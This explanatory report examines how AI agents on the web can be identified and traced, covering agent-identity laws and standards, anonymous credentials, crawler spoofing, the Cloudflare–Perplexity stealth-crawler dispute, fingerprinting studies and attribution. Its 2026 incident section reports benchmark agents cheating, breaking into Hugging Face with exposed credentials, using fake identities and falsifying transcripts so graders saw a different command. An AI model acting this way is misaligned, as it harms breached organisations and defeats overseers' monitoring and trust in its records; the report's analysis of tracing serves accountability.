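Governments could make identification compulsory, but neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law that requires an agent to identify itself to a website. The closest laws cover AI systems that deal with people. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An agent that only fills in forms on a website deceives no human reader, so it could probably comply with both laws while sending Chrome's user-agent string. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't require labels on web requests either.

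In June 2026 China's market regulator released a seven-part standard for connecting AI agents. It covers identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, and ways for agents to find each other and use tools. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes it as an effort to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. The state broadcaster CCTV said the standard would establish a unified framework for managing the identities of all AI agents, according to *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (Anews, 2026).

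Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that organisers at a conference in Beijing in July issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. Lin and Zhang call the standard's seven parts "guiding" rules, which suggests that companies can choose whether to follow them, and mention no penalty for an agent without a code. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for further standards on agent identifiers but doesn't yet prescribe how to authenticate an agent or establish its authority to act for a user.

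Estonia has a plan for identifying AI agents, though it has changed since it was announced. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The code would specify, for example, whether an agent may only view data or also prepare documents or payments up to a limit. Without a code, an agent in Estonia has to use a person's entire digital identity, because it can't legally log in or sign anything as itself. Bug.hr's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* notes that Michal gave no start date and didn't explain who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

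Writing in a personal capacity in August, Luukas Ilves (2026) argued in *Built for Delegation* that many reports had misunderstood the proposal. He explained that Estonia wanted to extend its existing systems for identity and delegated authority, not grant agents legal personhood. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* later described a version in which agents have no codes of their own. An agent could act for a person in government portals, and the person would remain responsible. This resembles the delegation credentials discussed earlier, and it wouldn't help a private shop recognise its visitors.

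| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Does it make agents identify themselves to websites? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Law in force | No, it protects people who interact with AI |
| California's bot law | Law in force | No, it prohibits certain deceptions of people |
| China's agent interconnection standard | Published standard, described as guiding | Provides identity codes, with no reported penalty for going without |
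| China's 2026–2030 plan | Plan | Not yet, it calls for more identifier standards |
| Estonia's proposal | Plan | No, it concerns delegation in government portals |

### Who decides which agents get in?

A legal duty to identify agents could do more harm than good if it gave a few companies control over which agents may use the web. Most site owners don't want to study every agent that visits, so they let a network company decide which ones to admit. If that company keeps a list of approved agents and blocks the rest by default, agents need its approval to reach a large part of the web.

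Small developers would have the most trouble getting permission. Under terms like United's, an agent that compares fares at 50 airlines would need 50 written permissions. OpenAI has the staff to negotiate them and enough users to interest the airlines, but a student with a new fare-comparison agent has neither. A company that decides which agents to allow may also compete with them, as Amazon does.

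Web Bot Auth partly answers this objection because it requires no central registration. The student can publish a key on her own domain and sign requests the same day, without asking Cloudflare or anyone else for permission.

A site that has never heard of a developer's domain has no particular reason to admit her agent. OpenAI asks site owners to set up a rule admitting its browser, but few would do that for her agent, so she would depend on the default setting. Open key directories give every developer a way to be recognised, but the network company can still decide what access recognised agents get.

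Small developers are already at a disadvantage, because a site that blocks by IP address may block them for what a previous user of the address did. With a signature, the student could build a reputation that stays with her domain. The danger comes from requiring identification while leaving admission to lists kept by private companies. If network companies had to publish their criteria, apply them to their own agents and hear appeals, she would at least know what to do to get in. Such rules would address the objection more directly than changing the signature format.

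### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential shows that its holder belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is. One way to make one is a blind signature, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it. The toy RSA key from earlier, with the public numbers 3 and 33 and the private key 7, is enough to show how this works:

1. The agent's software chooses a secret token, the number 4, and a secret blinding factor, the number 2. It computes 4 × 2³ = 32 and sends 32 to the issuer.
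2. The issuer checks that the agent's deployer qualifies for a token. It then raises 32 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which is 32.
3. The private key reverses the cubing of the blinding factor, so the result is the signature on 4 multiplied by 2. The software divides 32 by 2 and gets 16.
4. The agent gives a website the token 4 and the signature 16. The website computes 16³ = 4,096, whose remainder after division by 33 is 4, and accepts the token.

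The issuer has seen only the number 32. Even if it compares records with the website, it can't tell which deployer received the token 4, because a different token and blinding factor could also have produced 32. The website records the token as spent so that nobody can use it again. If the issuer gives each deployer 1,000 tokens a day, no deployer can make more than 1,000 visits a day with them, however many IP addresses it uses. The proposal by Rescorla and Barnes is also meant to combine anonymity with limits.

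This makes it harder to discriminate among agents. If Perplexity's agent and a hundred others presented tokens from the same issuer, Amazon couldn't tell from the tokens which one to exclude. But a site could still refuse all agents, as United nearly does, or recognise Perplexity's agent by its behaviour. The issuer would also become a gatekeeper, since it would decide which deployers qualify. Having several independent issuers would reduce that power, but only if sites accepted tokens from more than one or two of them.

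Blind signatures would severely limit tracing, since even the issuer couldn't tell an airline which deployer made a reservation. As a compromise, a site could let anonymous agents read pages but require a named deployer for reservations and purchases. The student's agent could then compare fares without anyone's written permission, and the airline would still know whom to contact about a booking.

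### State registries and surveillance

A state-run registry would reduce the power of network companies by giving more to the government. If every agent carried a permanent code that the state could link to a citizen, officials who obtained websites' logs could work out what that person had their agents read, buy and ask. Someone who uses an agent for medical questions and political news might have more to fear from this than from a shop that knows only their purchases. A government that could cancel the code could also shut the person's agents out of every service that required one.

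The 2,000 codes issued in Beijing went to agents serving industry, so they don't show that China is tracking people through personal agents. A registry of companies' agents also reveals much less than a registry of citizens' agents. But the codes could eventually cover much of daily life, since Anews describes an identity framework meant for all agents, and China's national plan targets more than 90% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2030.

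One safeguard is to split the information between two agencies, as in the Chinese pseudonym system described earlier. A government may be able to compel both agencies, so the split needs a further check. Requiring a court's approval would help in countries whose courts can refuse the government.

Another safeguard is to collect less. A public registry could list only deployers, while each deployer kept its users' names and released them only under a court order. Users who host their own agents would still be listed by name, unless they could use anonymous credentials for low-risk activities. Estonia's current plan avoids much of the problem because it is limited to government portals, where the state already knows which citizen has logged in. The state therefore learns little more than that the citizen used an agent. If Estonia required the same credential at shops and news sites, it could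 learn far more.

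## How can agent identities be faked or avoided?

A website that requires identifiers also has to work out whether they are genuine. Suppose the airline tries again to trace the forty unpaid reservations. It could reach the wrong conclusion in several ways:

- The agent sends no identifier, and the airline takes it for a person using Chrome.
- The agent sends another company's identifier, and the airline blames that company.
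- The agent sends the travel company's genuine identifier, but a thief is using a customer's account, and the trace ends at that customer.

A missing identifier leaves the airline with nobody to ask. A false identifier or a stolen account gives it an innocent party to accuse.

### Agents that give no name

Many chatbots don't identify themselves when they look something up on the web. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this without the companies' help. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and businesses. Each site had ten blanks, such as a person's home town, which the server filled in differently for each visitor, meaning each combination of user-agent string and network. One visitor might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. After two months, the researchers began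 asking chatbots about Alice. A chatbot that answered "New York" had probably used the page that the first visitor received.

Seiden and colleagues required at least two of a chatbot's answers to match details that the same visitor had received, because a single match could be a coincidence. The average site had 592 different visitors, so a chatbot that made up a home town could easily name one that some visitor had received. Each detail came from a list of at least 1,000 values, so they put the chance of two coincidental matches at about one in a million.

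In a test of 18 chatbots in March and April 2026, many got their information through visitors with the user-agent strings of ordinary browsers, and some rotated through several such strings. A site owner who relied on these strings would have counted the visitors as people.

Some chatbots also repeated details that the sites had given only to search engines' crawlers. The visits under the name of Google's crawler came from Google's own network, so the chatbots had probably taken the text from Google's search results. The sites could correctly identify Google from their logs, but they couldn't tell which chatbot later used the page.

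Agents that click and type can be just as hard to recognise. TollBit (2025) describes "masked web agents", which work through rented cloud browsers and look to publishers like human visitors.

### How often do bots forge the names of AI companies?

Three measurements from 2025 and 2026 give very different rates of spoofing. The largest, HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), took requests to the company's customers that carried the names of 16 AI crawlers and checked them against the network information that the crawlers' owners publish. *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) gives rates for DataDome's customers but doesn't explain how the company identified fakes. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) examined visits to websites at the researchers' institution. If at least 90% of a bot's visits came from one network, the researchers counted its visits from any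 other network as probable fakes.

| Measured by | Period | Share of requests that were fake |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | 16–29 July 2025 | 5.7% across all 16 crawlers, and about 16.5% for ChatGPT-User |
| DataDome | February 2026 | Nearly 2.4% for PerplexityBot, the highest rate it found |
| *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* | Published in 2025 | 0.4% for Google's crawler and 2.5% for Baidu's |

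OpenAI's software identifies itself as ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page for someone using ChatGPT. HUMAN Security counted about 2.0 million fake requests a day under that name and 10.1 million genuine ones, so about one in six was fake. DataDome counted 7.9 million fake ChatGPT-User requests in the following February, which must have been less than 2.4% of all requests under that name. The lower share doesn't show that spoofing declined, because the two companies have different customers and may use different tests.

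The number of fakes detected depends heavily on the test. HUMAN Security found that nearly all the fake ChatGPT-User requests came from the same Microsoft cloud network that OpenAI uses. A test that looks only for visits from unusual networks, as the institution's did, would miss almost all of them. The institution also filtered out some suspected fakes before the researchers could count them, which the researchers suggest is one reason their rates were low.

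These figures include only requests that carry a known crawler's name, so they miss agents that pretend to be people. HUMAN Security's figures also leave out ChatGPT's agent, which the company recognises by its signature.

A forged name can also get a company blamed for someone else's attack. GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026) describes visitors that used the names of crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between 28 July and 23 August 2026 while requesting files where applications store passwords and access keys. Some sent exactly the same identifying string as Anthropic's real crawler, ClaudeBot, so a site owner who checked only that string would have concluded that the requests came from Anthropic.

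GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, had several reasons to reject that conclusion. Six of the names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal numbers, and none of those addresses was on the lists that the four companies publish. The real ClaudeBot requested robots.txt more often than anything else, while visitors using the six forged names never did. One of the names, Google-Extended, is a term that site owners put in robots.txt to opt out of AI training. No crawler uses it as a name, so all 263,849 sessions that did were forged.

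GreyNoise had good evidence that the named companies were not responsible, but it didn't say who was.

To impersonate a deployer that signs its requests, an attacker must steal its private key or copy a signature. This should happen much less often than faking a name, although nobody appears to have published a rate. It could also do more damage, because a site has better reason to trust a valid signature.

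### The right deployer but the wrong user

Suppose a thief takes over the account of customer 3316 and tells the travel assistant to reserve forty seats. The airline verifies the travel company's signature, which is genuine. The travel company finds the right session in its log, which lists it under customer 3316. The trace therefore leads to the customer instead of the thief, even though every company involved did its job.

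The thief may not need the customer's password. After the customer logs in, the website gives their browser a session token so that they don't have to log in again on every page. Cloudflare's *2026 threat report* (2026) describes criminals who use malware to steal these tokens. Anyone who has the token is already logged in, so an extra login step, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, doesn't stop them.

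HUMAN Security reports that attempts to compromise accounts after login more than quadrupled in a year, to an average of 402,000 per organisation. This figure covers attempts against all kinds of accounts, so it doesn't measure how often someone takes over an account that controls an agent.

An account holder could also rent out access and later deny knowing about it, the straw-man problem that He and colleagues acknowledge in China's system.

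A delegation credential offers some protection if the customer has to approve each purchase with a key kept on their device. A thief with only the session token couldn't sign a new mandate, but could still misuse one that the customer had already signed. The travel company can also record how each session began, including the device and network. If a new device in another country opened the session in question while customer 3316 was using the assistant from his usual phone, the company would have reason to doubt that he made the reservations.

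### Cloudflare and Perplexity

A website can also try to recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. In August 2025, a public dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity showed how hard it can be to prove that such an identification is correct.

Perplexity runs a search service that answers questions using pages from the web. Some of Cloudflare's customers had used robots.txt to bar both of Perplexity's declared names and had blocked them with firewall rules, but complained that Perplexity could still get their content. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company tested the complaint:

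1. Cloudflare bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed and which nobody could easily discover.
2. It added robots.txt files that barred all bots, along with firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers.
3. It asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers about what was on them.
4. It found that when it blocked the declared crawler, another visitor came with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. This visitor used changing addresses that weren't on Perplexity's published list.

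Cloudflare says it identified the undeclared crawler with a fingerprint based on machine learning and network signals. It reported 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from Perplexity's declared agent. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler. It also ran the test on ChatGPT, which stopped after reading robots.txt, and no undeclared crawler followed.

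Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said that the bot it named "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Perplexity later said Cloudflare had mistaken the traffic of Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. It said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that its software fetches a page because a user has asked a question, whereas a traditional crawler copies millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked about them.

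If Perplexity's figure is right, it sent at most 1.5% of the undeclared requests:

45,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.015

That would undermine Cloudflare's estimate of the scale, but it wouldn't explain the test. Browserbase's other customers had no obvious reason to visit unadvertised domains, and Perplexity would have needed only a few requests to answer Cloudflare's questions. Dwyer said that Cloudflare's screenshots "show that no content was accessed", which contradicts Cloudflare's account.

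The test is therefore fairly strong evidence that Perplexity got around some blocks. The count of 3 to 6 million is less reliable because it depends on a fingerprint that Cloudflare didn't describe in detail and that might match many customers of the same browser service. Both companies also had money at stake. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and a month earlier had begun letting websites charge crawlers, while Perplexity needs access to pages to answer questions.

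Browserbase's records of which customer was using which browser could have settled the disagreement about scale. Browserbase now has a key directory for Web Bot Auth, but its signature would have settled only part of the disagreement. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for Browserbase* lists its access as "intermediary", so the signature alone wouldn't have shown which customer was in control.

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

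Three studies published in May and June 2026 tested how well fingerprinting works on agents that browse the web. All three had good results, though under controlled conditions.

*FP-Agent* built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 visits in total. The researchers recorded 418 technical details of the browsers, such as fonts and screen size, and 50 measures of typing, scrolling and mouse movement. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

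The classifier did much better with behaviour than with browser details. Its F1 score, which counts both false and missed matches and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.999 with behaviour and about 0.8 with browser details. Some agents had identical browser details when they ran on the same Mac, but their behaviour differed more. People typed much more slowly and irregularly than any of the agents, and the agents scrolled in jumps.

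The study also tested the seven agents against Cloudflare's bot detection, which caught only one, while FP-Agent caught all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent because the researchers had trained it on these same agents. A commercial product also has to handle new agents and avoid blocking the customers of the websites it protects.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents MARK, a system that identifies a website's visitors from their behaviour and their network connection. It records the timing of requests, how the visitor sets up an encrypted connection, the headers it sends and what it does on the page. In the researchers' own setting, MARK distinguished six agents from one another, from people and from traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Each kind of evidence filled gaps in the others. For instance, Claude and Gemini set up their connections in almost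 the same way but used the mouse and keyboard differently. But collecting this evidence took time, and after three requests MARK's F1 score was only a little above 0.6.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to test sites between January and May 2026. The sites were protected by common defences, including CAPTCHAs, computing puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. An agent succeeded if it got in and submitted a form containing a code that changed each time the page loaded. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still distinguish all six from people and from one another. They did this without using behaviour, by combining the network connection, the headers and the browser details. FP-Agent's browser test didn't use the connection or most of the headers, which may explain why it did worse.

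Fayolle and colleagues also found that features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. One likely reason is that a disguise produces combinations of details that real visitors rarely have. In the FP-Agent study, the agent Skyvern appeared to replace some of the details a browser normally reports with fixed values. Skyvern stood out because no other agent reported the same combination.

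### Software, not the deployer or the model

Three of the six agents in MARK's test were the open-source agent frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. MARK could distinguish them even though all three ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The differences must therefore have come from how the software around the model works, such as how it reads a page and moves the mouse.

This limits what a fingerprint can add to a trace. If the travel company and a scammer both use Browser Use, their agents may look the same to the airline. The airline could learn from a match which software to study, but not who deployed the agent. A fingerprint of a company's own product, such as ChatGPT Agent, is more informative because the deployer is known to be OpenAI, but it would still not identify the user or the session.

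The error rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. FP-Agent's best classifier made no mistakes in testing, but only about 109 of the test visits came from people. When a test finds no errors in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n:

3 ÷ 109 ≈ 2.8%

The real uncertainty is larger because each student made several visits and all the students came from one university. Fayolle and colleagues used their own computers to represent legitimate visitors, so their results reflect even less of the variety among real customers.

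When most visitors are people, even a classifier with a low error rate can wrongly flag many of them as agents. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits, of which 2,000 come from agents. A classifier that catches every agent and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 2,000 agents and 980 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors would be human.

An agent's behavior can also change. Claude normally filled in a text box all at once, but it typed key by key when a single line in the prompt for FP-Agent's forum task told the agents to do so. No other agent switched. The classifier still worked because its training data included both styles. A new version of an agent might behave in ways that the training data doesn't cover, and a classifier trained on people and seven agents has no category for an eighth agent. Sites would have to keep collecting new examples, and older matches might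 no longer be reliable.

### Planted identifiers and false accusations

Anyone who can copy an identifier can use it to frame its owner. A company could send a competitor's agent name while overloading a website, or a criminal could use ClaudeBot's name to draw attention away from themselves. An investigator therefore has to ask how likely each suspect was to leave that identifier. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

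new odds = old odds × P(identifier | A did it) ÷ P(identifier | B did it)

Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "if". Suppose investigators of a break-in think companies A and B are equally likely to be responsible, and the attacking agent sent A's name. If A would send its own name in 10% of its attacks and B would send A's name in 10% of its attacks (both figures are invented), the ratio is 1, and the name gives the investigators no reason to suspect one company more than the other.

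Suppose the request carries A's signature, and B would manage to steal and use A's key in only one attack in 1,000. The ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100, so the odds are 100 to 1 that A was responsible. But if the investigators learn that A's key had leaked before the attack, B could easily have used it, and the signature becomes much weaker evidence against A.

Identifiers are better evidence in accidents than in deliberate attacks. A malfunctioning agent will normally keep sending its usual identifier, and nobody is trying to frame its deployer. An attacker, however, has a reason to remove the identifier or replace it with someone else's. Investigators should therefore rely less on an identifier the more harmful and deliberate the action looks.

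An identifier should therefore never be the only evidence for an accusation. The airline could check whether the request came from an address the deployer publishes, then ask the deployer for a log entry with the same request ID. The pieces of evidence need to be independent. A name and a software fingerprint that match the same product prove little if anyone can download that product. GreyNoise advises sites to admit a crawler only when its fingerprint and its published address agree. That rule is sensible for granting access, but a public accusation needs more evidence, such as payment records or logs from a cloud provider with no stake in the dispute.

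Because deployers can be framed, a guilty one can also claim that someone copied its name or stole its key. Its own log doesn't prove its innocence, because the deployer could have deleted the relevant entries. A deployer that withdrew its key and reported the theft before the attack has a much stronger defence than one that mentions a theft only after being accused.

Governments need the same caution, because they may respond to an attack with sanctions or an attack of their own before anyone discovers a mistake. Someone who wanted to turn two countries against each other could plant an identity code issued in one of them. Even a genuine code would show only where somebody had registered the agent. To hold the government responsible, investigators would also need evidence that it had directed the agent or knowingly allowed the attack.

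## What did the incidents of 2026 show about tracing agents?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not accuse anyone. Four days later, OpenAI realised that the agents involved were probably its own. OpenAI had been running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for finding and exploiting software flaws, and hundreds of the agents had looked for ways to cheat.

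This is the best-documented case of tracing an AI agent, because both companies published detailed accounts and outside researchers examined some of the logs. Much less is known about the other incidents of 2026, but in several of them outsiders took months to learn whose agent was involved.

### From the break-in to a name

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
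| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take an internal server offline |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine first reveals confidential settings to an agent |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
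| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August report, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The trace took about nine days from the first leak, or four from Hugging Face's disclosure.

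Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts, flagged it while the agents were still active or soon afterwards. OpenAI had seen its ExploitGym agents misbehave twice before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They didn't themselves delay the trace, but OpenAI could have used them to work out where to look on 16 July.

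OpenAI first treated itself as a possible victim and asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's conference talk, dates this contact to 16 July. The alert that finally made OpenAI investigate came from agents' later activity on its own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection.

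### What Hugging Face could see on its own

By 16 July, Hugging Face had found that the agents worked through many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code, and apparently ran on software built for security research. This was close to the truth, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model the agents used or who had deployed them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without publicly naming a suspect.

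Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions, and much of it came from the agents themselves. The agents had taken over a sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, so Hugging Face apparently had a large part of the agents' activity log when it disclosed the intrusion, but it still couldn't say who had deployed them.

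A recovered log is more helpful when the agent is a public product. In a separate case reported in June, investigators found complete session logs from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server that an attacker had taken over. According to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the logs included the attacker's prompts. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the logs described the compromise of at least 14 companies. Unlike Hugging Face, these investigators knew which developers to ask about the accounts involved.

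Addresses and account names were also misleading, and an investigator following them would have reached several innocent parties before OpenAI. Requests from the sandbox led to Modal's customer. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed online, and anything they did with these would appear under the names of uninvolved users. Once inside, they used Hugging Face's own machines to run a program that fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds.

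The agents had broken into one Modal customer's application, but even afterwards it was easy to give the wrong impression of Modal's role. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes a correction to Hugging Face's account of the incident and Modal's statement that its platform had not been compromised.

The agents' tools gave few clues to their origin. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analyses 510 files that the security company HiddenLayer retrieved from two public repositories the agents had used for storage. The agents produced well-constructed encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials on the same day. HiddenLayer concludes that the quality of such tools reveals very little about who built them.

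The agents' searches were a better clue. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for the names of the benchmark suite and the group that publishes its grading service. This suggested that somebody was running a test, though it didn't show who. HiddenLayer published its analysis ten days after OpenAI came forward, so the analysis doesn't show that an outsider could have used this clue in time.

Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face avoided the risk of a false accusation by acknowledging what it didn't know.

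### How the two investigations met

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff examined files from an account that the agents had used for storage at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

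The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because anyone could have copied them. HiddenLayer found live credentials in the agents' public repositories, and the login for the storage account had leaked online before the agents used it. But an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's evidence too. The three matches together made a strong case, which OpenAI could then check against its agents' own records.

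It is also unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI by itself from the server name, because OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or whether it was recognisable as OpenAI's. If the name was recognisable, a more thorough search of the logs might have ended the trace before 20 July.

No one independent of OpenAI has checked its account of how it responded to the incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July and excluded its own response.

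### The logs that METR received

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They couldn't search its systems directly, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI gave them two main sets:

- a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files
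- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning

OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for a piece of text associated with the board. To see whether this search had missed many agents, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. Some transcripts were incomplete, partly because resetting an agent's environment had erased recent activity.

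They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They attributed about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but didn't show when each action happened. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct this with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated when the actions happened and checked their method against exact times for 20 of them. The estimates were good enough to put events in order, but matching one agent's action to one entry in Hugging Face's log would be harder.

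Some of the records were also false. The agents thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

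OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts that METR received. The two reports may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to search and summarise the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The model made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. Their broad account is more reliable than any one anecdote because they could compare the transcripts with the message board.

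### The other incidents

OpenAI's review of its agents also found smaller cases. In a July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used four accounts at four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it was notifying the services' owners.

Other organisations disclosed incidents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained access to three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident during a test in May. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September that an agent had accessed a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In late July, agents in test runs by the UK AI Security Institute,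 a government body, used fake identities.

| Case | When the agents acted | Who noticed first | When the deployer made the link | When others learned whose agents they were | Interval from action to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July, publicly on 21 July | 9 days from the first leak |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | August, day unknown | 10 September | 84 days |
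| Anthropic's three organisations | From April, exact dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July at the latest | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's test | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown | About 3 to 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | Probably by 26 August | Probably 5 weeks or less |

The last row is an inference. Wijk and colleagues cited an incident report from the institute on 26 August, which probably covers the same runs. It is also unknown whom the affected parties first suspected, if anyone, in the other three organisations' cases and the Medicare portal case.

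The intervals can include delays in reporting as well as the time needed for tracing. In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access in August but didn't report it until 10 September, so between 10 and 40 of the 84 days passed after it knew. A better identifier wouldn't have shortened that delay, but a legal deadline for telling affected parties could have.

The long intervals may also reflect how little the affected parties noticed. Hugging Face was looking for an intruder that had reached several of its internal systems, but a service operator who sees one unusual login may never investigate.

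### Would signed requests have shortened the trace?

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a signature or any other agent identifier in the traffic. It is unknown whether the agents in the table's other cases carried one.

OpenAI signs the requests its public browser agent makes. The software around the model adds the signature, so even a publicly available model such as GPT-5.6 Sol can run in an internal test where its requests aren't signed.

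If OpenAI had used a signing proxy for its test systems, the signature would have reached the Modal sandbox, but the requests that the sandbox then sent to Hugging Face wouldn't have carried it. Some traffic may have taken a more direct route, because from 8 July agents tried to fetch material from Hugging Face through a server on OpenAI's own network. If Hugging Face had received and checked a signature on one of those requests, it could have contacted OpenAI by 13 July, a week before the companies made the connection.

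That estimate is a best case because it assumes that the agents would have left through the proxy and that Hugging Face would have connected those early requests with the later break-in. A published list of test addresses could have provided the same lead.

Identifiers might have saved more time in the Medicare case. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, any service could have searched its old logs for a known OpenAI identifier. If the portal had kept a record of one from 18 June and its staff had searched on 22 July, the government would have known 50 days before OpenAI told it, even if the staff had noticed nothing unusual in June.

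The fake identities in the UK tests show a limit of labels that agents write themselves. An agent that invents a person to get an account could also invent a deployer. An identifier is useful in such a case only if it comes from software that the agent can't change and the receiving service checks it.

### Would instance identifiers have helped?

An instance identifier wouldn't have led Hugging Face to OpenAI unless it also included the deployer's name or a place to look it up. The identifier would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where tens of thousands of agents were running.

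OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for an internal server, so no one could tell them apart in a log organised by credential. For security reasons, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs after the alert of 5 July, but separate credentials also make tracing easier.

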